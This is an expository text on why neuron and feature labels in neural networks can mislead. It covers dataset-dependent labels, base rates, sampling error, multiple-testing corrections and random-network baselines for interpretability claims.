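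Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a direction that includes some of this variation reflects how the network works rather than a mistake. They also note that swapping the GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer to the other name only 4.2% of the time. They often see accuracies around 85% in their own work, so they regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the choice of name, so a component is important if swapping it removes half of the preference, even if that swap alone seldom changes the answer.

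Wu and colleagues also apply the check to $h_3$, the neuron that does pass on the input. After they remove the part with no path to the output, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject a genuine direction. But the definition of the swap requires a direction of length 1, and they don't rescale the shortened one. With rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. The illusory direction also passes, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works.

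The GPT-2 results are better evidence, and the comparison with the whole layer is the most informative. A swap that works for part of a layer but fails for all of it shows that the part can control the output, but not that the model normally passes the information through that layer. This can happen with a single neuron too. If one neuron pushes the model towards French words whenever the text is French, and another pushes equally hard against them, their effects cancel, but changing either neuron alone will change the output. Swapping larger groups that contain the neuron is a simple way to look for such cancellation.

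### Detecting a property and producing it

"French text" can describe the inputs that activate a neuron or the outputs that the neuron makes more likely. The two are hard to separate in ordinary text, because French words usually follow French words. They are easier to separate with a prompt such as "Translate into French: good morning", where the text so far is English. At the end of this prompt, a neuron that detects French should be inactive, while a neuron that helps produce French should already be active. Suppressing the second neuron should make the model less likely to answer with "bonjour".

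Top-activating examples and the other statistical criteria show only which inputs activate a unit, so they can miss units such as the feature in Gemma 2 2B that promotes words beginning with R.

A researcher can describe a neuron by its output by raising its activation and listing the words whose probability rises most. A quicker method is to multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that converts the model's final layer into word scores. This works best for neurons near the end of the model, because an early neuron acts mostly through later layers and its direct effect on the word scores may reveal little. The output description is the one that matters for steering, since a neuron that recognises French perfectly may do nothing to make the model write it.

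Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, compared how well neurons' activations identify a trait with the effect of changing those activations. They used 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits, such as extraversion or agreeableness. In Llama 3 8B, they used average precision to rank neurons by how well their activations distinguished the statements for each trait. They then set the top 30% of neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements. They could also set the neurons for the statement's true trait to a very low value.

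They measured the effect with a linear probe that reads the trait from the model's internal state, and by asking the model to name the trait. Changing neurons in a single layer switched the probe's reading to the target trait more than 80% of the time for some traits, but had almost no effect on the model's answer. Changing neurons throughout the model did switch the answer, but only about 50% of the time even for the traits where this worked best. For some targets, the model often switched to extraversion instead.

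The probe's reading is much easier to shift than the answer, because the probe reads the state that the intervention has just changed, while the answer also depends on every later layer. A shift in a probe's reading therefore isn't evidence that the model uses the neurons. The 50% is evidence of an effect on the output, but it comes from changing nearly a third of the neurons at once, so it supports a claim about a large set and doesn't justify labeling any single neuron in it. With 12 statements per trait, the 99th percentile is also close to the highest activation observed. Each neuron may stay within its normal range, but ordinary text is unlikely to push so many of them to their maximum together.

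## Why can a neuron's label change with the dataset?

A label describes how a neuron behaves on one probing dataset, so the same neuron in the same network can get a different label on other inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known example.

### Three labels for one BERT neuron

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and read the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, three of the datasets suggested three different labels:

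| Dataset | Sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | 58,645 | They begin with a date and describe a past event |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone takes an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

The fourth dataset was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia.

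To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers examined 25 random neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets of ten sentences. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a direction or a random sample. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
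|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets, but that average may be based on very few neurons. The counts for each dataset add up to 25, so "25 neurons" may mean 25 sets of sentences rather than 25 neurons examined in all four datasets.

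The most important comparison is with random directions, which produced patterns as often as the neurons did, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is a special unit. These "neurons" were the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer outputs for a whole sentence. They aren't neurons in the narrow sense that Elhage and colleagues use, so there was less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at two earlier layers and believe that the illusion occurs there too.

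### Why each dataset has its own pattern

The 768 numbers place each sentence at a point in space, and a neuron's activation is the sentence's position along one axis. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four datasets fill largely separate regions of this space, and that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along an axis are therefore of a different kind in each dataset.

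Pooling the datasets wouldn't solve this. For each pair of datasets, the researchers compared the activation ranges of a neuron's two top-ten lists, and the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. When they don't overlap, the pooled top ten comes entirely from one dataset.

Patterns appear within each dataset partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the edge of a region often resemble one another. A few unusual sentences can also dominate the neurons' top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the others filled 48% of the places in these lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The label "song meanings" may therefore reflect Quora's oddest questions as much as it reflects neuron 221. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

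Some of the patterns were probably imaginary. At least one annotator saw a pattern in half of the random sets, and the average number of patterns per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across annotators.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving that way leads to more sentences about mathematics.
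- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region that one dataset fills.
- A local concept is a cluster. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but they don't become more common in any particular direction.

A neuron's label can leave out the dataset only if it describes a global concept, meaning one that holds across datasets. To look for such concepts, the researchers divided each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest group to the highest. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of word-neuron pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in any single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce far fewer pairs that pass in all four, so BERT has some global directions. The words that changed steadily for the most neurons were common ones such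 as "can", "is" and "are", which suggests that the global directions have more to do with grammar or style than with topics.

Some pairs (7.4%) changed steadily in both the novels and the question-answering passages. In about a fifth of these, the word became more common in one dataset and less common in the other. Among pairs that changed steadily in both Wikipedia datasets, only about 2% reversed in this way.

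### Neurons tied to one next word

Other neurons may be less exposed to the illusion. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Such a neuron's outgoing weights closely match the model's vector for one token, so activating the neuron makes that token more likely to come next. They argue that these neurons should behave more consistently than the ones in BERT. They also took their prompts from The Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text. Every list of top prompts included text from at least two parts of The Pile, and 37 of the 50 lists included text from three to five parts.

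The argument is convincing for the neuron's effect on the output, because its weights are the same whatever text the model reads. It doesn't establish which inputs activate the neuron. In GPT-2 Large, the neuron for "number" activated before rankings such as "number one" and before phrases such as "passport number". Labels for those inputs would differ between a dataset of music charts and a dataset of official forms. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's highest activations occurred only in one kind of text, but they didn't compare datasets to test this.

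### Two collections of photographs

Labels also change when a formula chooses them from a fixed list. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a place classifier using two photograph datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They found 123 neurons that had a label with an IoU above the usual cut-off of 0.04 in both datasets. Of these, 60 got very different labels according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its supplement. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" in ADE20k (IoU 0.07) and "horse" in Pascal (0.17).

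Neuron 239 may respond to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that this is the usual explanation, because for 62 of the 69 neurons, the label from one collection scored below 0.04 in the other. But a label can also score near zero because a collection has few examples of it or uses another name. ADE20k has the labels "autobus" and "plane" where Pascal has "bus" and "airplane". One neuron was labelled "tent" in ADE20k and "bus" in Pascal. It scored zero for "bus" in ADE20k, perhaps only because the name is different there. Neurons that respond to several properties could therefore explain more of the disagreement than Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest.

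The photographs also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

The choice of dataset also affected directions. For each of 32 properties, Ramaswamy and colleagues found one direction in the activations using ADE20k and another using Pascal. Each direction predicted the property well in its own dataset, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the cosine similarity between the two directions for the same property averaged about 0.09, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The two directions might still agree on most photographs, because very different weights can give similar predictions when neurons are correlated. Testing each direction on the other dataset would show whether they do.

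### When only the base rate changes

A label's score can change even if the neuron responds to the property in exactly the same way. Suppose the French neuron keeps its sensitivity, $s = 0.80$, and its false-alarm rate, $f = 120/9{,}900 = 0.012$, which is the share of non-French inputs that activate it. If $\gamma$ is the base rate of French, the positive predictive value is

$$P(\text{French} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{s\gamma}{s\gamma + f(1-\gamma)}$$

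| Share of inputs that are French | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.985 |

An activation multiplies the odds that a text is French by $s/f = 66$. When 1% of inputs are French, the odds rise from 1:99 to 66:99, a probability of 0.40. When half are French, they rise from 1:1 to 66:1, a probability of 0.985. A researcher who builds a balanced dataset of French and non-French text will therefore find that nearly everything that activates the neuron is French, even though most of what activates it on ordinary text is not.

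Base rates can also determine which label scores highest. Suppose a neuron is active on 80% of French texts, 80% of texts about chess, and nothing else. In a dataset with 100 French texts and 10 about chess, it is active on 80 French texts and 8 chess texts, so "French" has an F1 of 0.85 and "chess" has 0.16. If the dataset has 10 French texts and 100 about chess, the scores swap and the neuron is labeled "chess" instead.

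One remedy is to compute the score as if every dataset had the same base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) examines a calibrated F1 that rescales the number of false alarms to match a chosen base rate. For the French neuron and a base rate of 50%, the 120 false alarms count as 1.2, and the calibrated F1 is 0.88 whatever the original share of French text. This makes scores comparable across datasets, but in the paper's simulations the calibrated F1 varied a lot when a dataset had few examples of the property. It also doesn't measure how well the neuron does on ordinary text, where its F1 is 0.53.

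### When sensitivity changes too

Medical tests depend on base rates in the same way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that a positive result is stronger evidence of a disease when the disease is common, and makes the simplifying assumption that a test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are stable. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review in which sensitivity or the false-alarm rate varied with the disease's prevalence in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. Patients in different populations can have different forms of a disease, and a test may detect some forms better than others.

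A neuron's sensitivity can also depend on the form a property takes. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which software can convert between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets without changing a word. Karne chose sparse-autoencoder features of the language model Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described a meaning, such as "Olympic athletes". The next table shows how often these features were inactive on the same sentence in another form.

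| Form of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

In the later layer, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. This comparison is somewhat biased against Serbian, because Karne selected features that already responded to the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, since neither was used in the selection. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms that were most common in the model's training data. Karne also measured each feature's activation only at the end of the sentence, so some features counted as misses may have been active earlier.

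### How far a measured score can be from the true one

Even if a dataset comes from the right source, a finite sample can favour the wrong label by luck. Yan and colleagues put a limit on this error. They assume that the inputs are independent random draws from some population, and call a label's score over that whole population its true similarity. For accuracy, with $n$ inputs and $|C|$ candidate labels, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every label's measured score is within this distance of its true score:

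$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits the chance that one label's measured accuracy is off by more than a given amount. Yan and colleagues cap this chance at $\delta/|C|$ for each label, so the chance that at least one label is off by more than that amount is at most $\delta$.

With 10,000 inputs, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.023. Adding candidates raises $r$ only slightly, to 0.026 with 20,000 of them. Halving $r$ requires four times as many inputs.

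Other scores depend on fewer inputs. Sensitivity, for instance, uses only the inputs with the property. For the French neuron and 1,000 candidates, the formulas in the paper give these margins:

| Score | Measured value | Effective number of inputs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.986 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 0.36 | 220 | 0.16 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.40 | 200 | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 100 | 0.23 |
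| AUROC | 0.89 | 99 | 0.23 |

Accuracy has the smallest margin, but that doesn't make it the best score, because always answering "not French" would do just as well.

The winning label's true score is at most two margins below the best candidate's. For IoU, two margins is 0.31, which is a weak guarantee when the measured value is only 0.36. But this is a worst-case bound, and the typical sampling error for a single label here would be about 0.03.

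Scores are much harder to estimate for rare properties. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs have a property, the margin for sensitivity and AUROC is 0.73, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Yan and colleagues confirmed in simulations that these two scores settle much more slowly than IoU and positive predictive value when a property occurs in 0.1% of inputs. Part of this difference is less meaningful than it looks, because the true IoU and positive predictive value in that simulation were both about 0.02, and even a small error could be a large fraction of that.

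### Returning a set of labels

A researcher can also check directly how much a label depends on the particular inputs in the sample. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats.
2. Run the labelling method on it and record the winning label.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, collect labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

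The result is a set of labels instead of a single one. The repetitions take little extra computation because the network has to process the inputs only once. In a test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 repetitions added about 30% to the running time.

Labels were much more stable in some image classifiers than in others. In ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave a neuron its most frequent label in 79% of runs on average, and about two labels covered 90% of runs. In ConvNeXt, the most frequent label appeared in only 28% of runs, and covering 90% took seven labels. Reporting only one label per neuron for ConvNeXt would hide most of this uncertainty.

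Yan and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other candidate's by some minimum margin. In the French example, using IoU and 1,000 candidates, the proof guarantees nothing unless that margin is more than about 0.26. The scores of labels such as "French" and "French or Italian" would rarely differ by that much. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same inputs. If the original sample is misleading, every run is likely to be wrong in the same way. The set is therefore more useful for showing that a label is unstable than for guaranteeing that the right label has been included.

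Neither the bound nor the bootstrap accounts for a change of distribution. With 164,246 Quora questions and 1,000 candidate labels, the margin for accuracy would be only 0.006. The data would give strong evidence of how neuron 221 responds to Quora questions, but none of how it responds to novels. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample contains only Quora questions.

### Stating the inputs as part of the claim

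If a label always depends on the inputs, a researcher can specify those inputs precisely. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) proposes a way to do this and applies it to OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. The properties are 188 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, which repeats a block of code.

Hand-written prompts keep everything around the loop fixed, so a result may hold only for those prompts. Passages of real code vary in ways that nobody has recorded. Wilam instead generates prompts from a written list of everything that can vary around the loop, including variable names, nesting, length and neighbouring code. Each feature appears about as often as it does in a collection of 253,398 Python files. There are three sets of prompts:

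- Set A contains the element in its normal role, such as "for" starting a loop.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role, such as "for" in a comment or a piece of quoted text.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any particular element.

Set C shows how much each neuron's activation normally varies. An activation $x$ becomes $z = (x - \mu_0)/\sigma_0$, where $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. A neuron's entry in the profile is then

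$$\text{profile} = \bar{z}_A - \bar{z}_B$$

Suppose a neuron's activation normally varies by 0.5 and averages 3.0 on loops and 2.0 on "for" in comments and text. Its entry is (3.0 − 2.0) / 0.5 = 2, so its activation is higher on loops than on the word alone by twice its normal variation. A neuron that responds equally to "for" everywhere has an entry of 0, even if its activation on loops is very high.

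Wilam draws sets A and B twice and computes a profile from each draw. The distance between the two profiles serves as a unit of noise. Nine checks then test how far the profiles can be trusted:

| Question | Result in OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|
| Do the two draws give the same profile? | Median cosine similarity of 0.986 |
| How many prompts does a stable profile need? | A median of 56 out of 720 |
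| Does the length of the prompt matter? | Yes, for 8 of the 31 elements tested |
| Does the mix of surrounding features matter? | Yes: changing it moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the error intervals wide enough? | Not for 33 of 188 elements |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring code? | Not for any of the 8 elements tested |
| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? | The real profile was at least 7 times as large as nearly all shuffled ones |
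| Do two halves of the same set give a profile? | The real profile was at least 6 times as large as nearly all of these |
| Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | Hardly at all |

Only the shuffling and split-half checks can disqualify a profile, and all 31 elements tested passed both. The other results limit what a researcher may conclude. The effect of the mix is most relevant to labels that change with the dataset. With the neuron, the Python element and the method held fixed, changing the surroundings changed the profile more than drawing new prompts did. Still, 2.34 noise units is a modest change in absolute terms, and the median cosine similarity between the old and new profiles was 0.91. Wilam points out that the noise unit is also too small, because both draws use the same eight basic code patterns for each element.

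For each Python element, Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries its carriers, which makes 7,373 of the model's 147,456 neurons. The two draws shared 87% of the carriers for the "for" loop. Python also uses "for" inside a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list, and the two uses shared only about a quarter of their carriers. The model also has different tokens for an indented "for" and one at the start of a line, and loops with the two tokens shared only about half of their carriers. The label "neurons for the word *for*" would therefore miss most of the difference between loops and comprehensions, and "neurons for loops" isn't quite right either, because the carriers also vary with the token.

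The carriers also affect what the model predicts. Wilam set them to zero and measured the prediction error at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. For 14 of 16 elements, removing the carriers raised the error more than removing random sets of the same size did on average. This is evidence about thousands of neurons together, so it doesn't show what any single neuron does.

The choice of what counts as ordinary still affects which neurons are selected. When Wilam measured the ordinary spread over broader kinds of position, the median overlap with the original carriers was between 73% and 87%. The neighbouring code is a more serious problem for some elements. For "with", another Python statement, correcting the mismatch between sets A and B moved the profile by 5.5 noise units, so much of the original profile came from the code around the statement. Wilam tested only one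 model and one programming language, and hasn't yet compared profiles from generated prompts with profiles from real code.

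## How many labels would appear by chance?

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 neurons. Testing each one against 1,000 properties gives about 37 million neuron-property pairs. A statistical test gives each pair a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one if the neuron and the property were unrelated. About 5% of unrelated pairs have a p-value below 0.05. So even if no neuron were related to any property, a researcher who used that threshold would assign about 1.8 million labels, or 50 per neuron.

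### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 36,864,000, or about 1.4 in a billion. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false label in the whole search, to at most 5%. The French neuron easily meets the corrected threshold. It is active on 2% of inputs, so by chance it would be active on about 2 of the 100 French inputs, but it is active on 80.

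Bonferroni can reject many weaker relationships that are real. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient, because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted labels that are false. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to groups of neurons. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k\alpha}{m}$$

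and accepts the first $k$ pairs. If the rule accepts 100,000 of the 37 million pairs at $\alpha = 0.05$, their p-values are all below 0.00014, and we should expect up to 5,000 of them to be false. That may be fine for a catalogue of labels. It is less useful for a claim about one neuron, because nobody knows which 5,000 are false. The guarantee also assumes independent tests, and testing one neuron for "dog" and "animal" gives related results.

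### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates a p-value without assuming anything about the shape of the activations. The researcher shuffles the property marks among the inputs, recomputes the score, and repeats this $B$ times:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real marks}}{1 + B}$$

If the neuron and the property are unrelated, the real marks are one of $B+1$ equally likely arrangements, which is why the formula adds 1. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, point out that genetics researchers often left out the 1. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 unrelated genes would then get a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any correction. In the GPT-2 search, the same mistake would produce about 37,000 false labels that no correction could remove.

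With the correct formula, 1,000 shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. Getting below the Bonferroni threshold would take about 737 million shuffles. Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't help much, since with 1,000 shuffles it would accept pairs only if at least about 737,000 of them scored higher than all their shuffles.

The max-statistic test avoids this problem:

1. Shuffle the inputs' marks for all the properties together, so that an input marked "dog" and "animal" keeps both marks.
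2. Score all 37 million pairs and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat $B$ times.
4. Compare each real score with this list of highest scores, using the same formula.

*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain scans, explains that a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its highest chance score exceeds the threshold. A p-value of 0.001 from this test therefore already accounts for the whole search, and 1,000 shuffles are plenty. Shuffling all the marks together also preserves the relationships between properties and between neurons, which a Bonferroni correction does not use.

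Knauer and colleagues used this test in ConceptTracer, once for a neuron's information about a diagnosis and once for its selectivity, and combined the two p-values with a Bonferroni correction. If they did this by doubling the smaller p-value, as Knauer and Rodner had, a pair of neuron and diagnosis can be significant because of information alone or selectivity alone.

The max-statistic test works best when chance scores vary by about the same amount for every property. AUROC doesn't meet this condition. Suppose 36,864 independent neurons are all unrelated to a property, and their activations have no ties. The best of them would typically score:

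| Inputs with the property, out of 10,000 | Best AUROC by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 |

A single threshold for all three properties would have to be above 0.84, so it would reject an AUROC of 0.70 for the common property, even though a score that high would almost never occur by chance. Dividing each score's distance from 0.5 by its standard deviation under shuffling largely solves this.

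Real models show the same effect. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, scored single dimensions of four language models by how well their sign separated 50 chosen tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. For real categories such as animals or emotions, the best dimension averaged 0.85 to 0.88. For random sets of 50 tokens, the best dimension reached 0.63 to 0.65 in the top 5% of sets, so the right baseline is these values rather than 0.5. The real categories clearly scored higher, but a list of animals is also a list of ordinary English nouns, whereas random tokens have nothing in common. A dimension that separates such nouns from code and other languages would therefore score above this baseline for many categories at once.

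### Choosing and scoring a label on the same data

Suppose a neuron is unrelated to all 1,000 candidate properties, each present in 100 of 10,000 inputs. Its AUROCs will mostly lie within 0.03 of 0.5, but the highest will be about 0.59. On new inputs, the label with that AUROC would score about 0.5. Choosing the highest-scoring label can also inflate the score of a correct label, because the chosen label is usually one whose score was raised by chance on that dataset.

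*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". To avoid it, the researcher can choose the label on one part of the data and score it on another. Text should be split by document, since tokens from the same document are too similar to count as new data. Testing only the chosen label also leaves one test per neuron instead of 1,000, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to 1.4 in a million.

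Reusing data can be valid. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to a general ban and cites a narrower rule, under which reuse is harmful when the selection and the test result are related even when there is no real effect. Dropping neurons that are almost never active doesn't use the property marks, so a later permutation test on the same inputs is still valid. The max-statistic test is also valid, because every shuffle repeats the whole search, but it corrects only the p-value and leaves the winning score too high.

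Two studies of an image classifier treated labels as hypotheses and tested them on newly retrieved images. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) applies a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of activations in two groups of images, to 20 labels that had passed a first check. Nineteen passed, including "crosswalk". *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) uses the same design and reports that the crosswalk neuron was also active on 29% of the images retrieved for other labels. The label has statistical support, but many of the neuron's activations have nothing to do with crosswalks.

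### Significant but weak

A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the relationship. Suppose a neuron is active on 200 of our 10,000 inputs, and 16 of those 200 are French. That is eight times as many as expected by chance, and enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold for 37 million tests. Yet the neuron is inactive on 84% of the French inputs, and 92% of its active inputs aren't French, which gives it an F1 of 0.11.

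With more data, even weaker relationships pass a significance test. If a neuron is active on 10.5% of 500,000 inputs with a property and 10.0% of 500,000 without it, the p-value is below one in a quadrillion, but a difference of half a percentage point is too small to justify a label. A corrected p-value can rule out chance, but a researcher also needs a minimum score, set in advance, to exclude labels that are real but trivial.

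### Selective units in untrained networks

Even a strong relationship that holds up on new data may not come from training. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and looked for units with higher activations on faces than on other images. At a significance threshold of 0.001, they found an average of 250 among the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. They didn't correct for the number of tests, but at most about 43 would be expected by chance. As a group, the units also had higher activations on faces in four sets of new images, and scrambling the faces reduced their activations. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet and found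 units that responded to particular numbers of dots.

A random network can do this because its activations still depend on the input. In a random language model the size of GPT-2 small, where each neuron is active on a random 1% of the vocabulary, about 370 neurons would be active on "de" and about four on both "de" and "le". Nearly every French sentence longer than a few words contains one of those tokens, so each of these four neurons would activate on most French sentences but on only about 18% of 20-token English sentences. They would pass a permutation test and do equally well on new text, although the model has learned nothing about French.

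### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for testing thousands of places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation of a system known to contain nothing relevant.

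The paper's main example is a BERT with random weights. 300 sentences from film reviews were run through the network, and the activations were averaged over each sentence. The main directions of variation in each layer were then correlated with whether the review was positive, and many of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. The paper acknowledges that these correlations are easy to dismiss, since they are weak and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. A probe trained on the random network's layers also did better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

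The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. The p-value formula is the same as for shuffled labels, with $B$ now the number of random networks. The paper applied this test to probes on whole layers, with 100 random networks for each property:

| Property | Model | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
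| Part of speech | BERT | Highest accuracy in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | Final layers clearly better |

For locations, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. Most of what a probe finds in the middle of this model therefore comes from the names themselves, and training improves on that only slightly.

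A larger test might well find a difference for film reviews, since the probes used only 1,000 sentences and the trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in later layers. According to the paper, the other layers do contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the words, and random layers pass it on.

A single neuron in the trained network, such as neuron 5, has no counterpart in a random network. To apply this test fairly to single neurons, one has to compare the best neuron in the trained network with the best neuron in each random network, chosen by the same procedure from the same number of neurons. A test at the 5% level gives a false positive up to 5% of the time, so someone who tests 1,000 properties has to correct for 1,000 tests. This applies even when the null networks are fully random, although the paper argues that no dead salmons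 can remain in that case.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Automatic labelling can have the same problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature.

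In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so the vector carried no information about which token it was. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

The labels in the random models may well be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every layer, while in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. A label such as "the token *school*" is easy to write and check, so it scores well even though the feature is of little interest.

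Their explanation for why such features survive random layers starts with an input $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of properties, most of them absent, and $D$ compresses the list into fewer numbers. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is the same list of properties, compressed differently. An autoencoder can look for it in either form. In experiments with small networks, random layers even seemed to make activations easier to describe with a few features. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score doesn't establish that they do.

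Work in 2026 has mostly extended this criticism. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In the best-performing baseline, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder, and 0.69 for predicting a property from a single feature, compared with 0.72.

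These figures make random features look better than they are. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a different, learned direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of the model they used, the similarity between two random directions rarely exceeds 0.1. Stricter baselines did worse. In one, the weights that determine what activates each feature stayed random, and only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. The best single feature in that version still predicted properties with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since some of tens of thousands will match a property by chance. Such a match can still be real, as it is for the random neurons that respond to "de" and "le".

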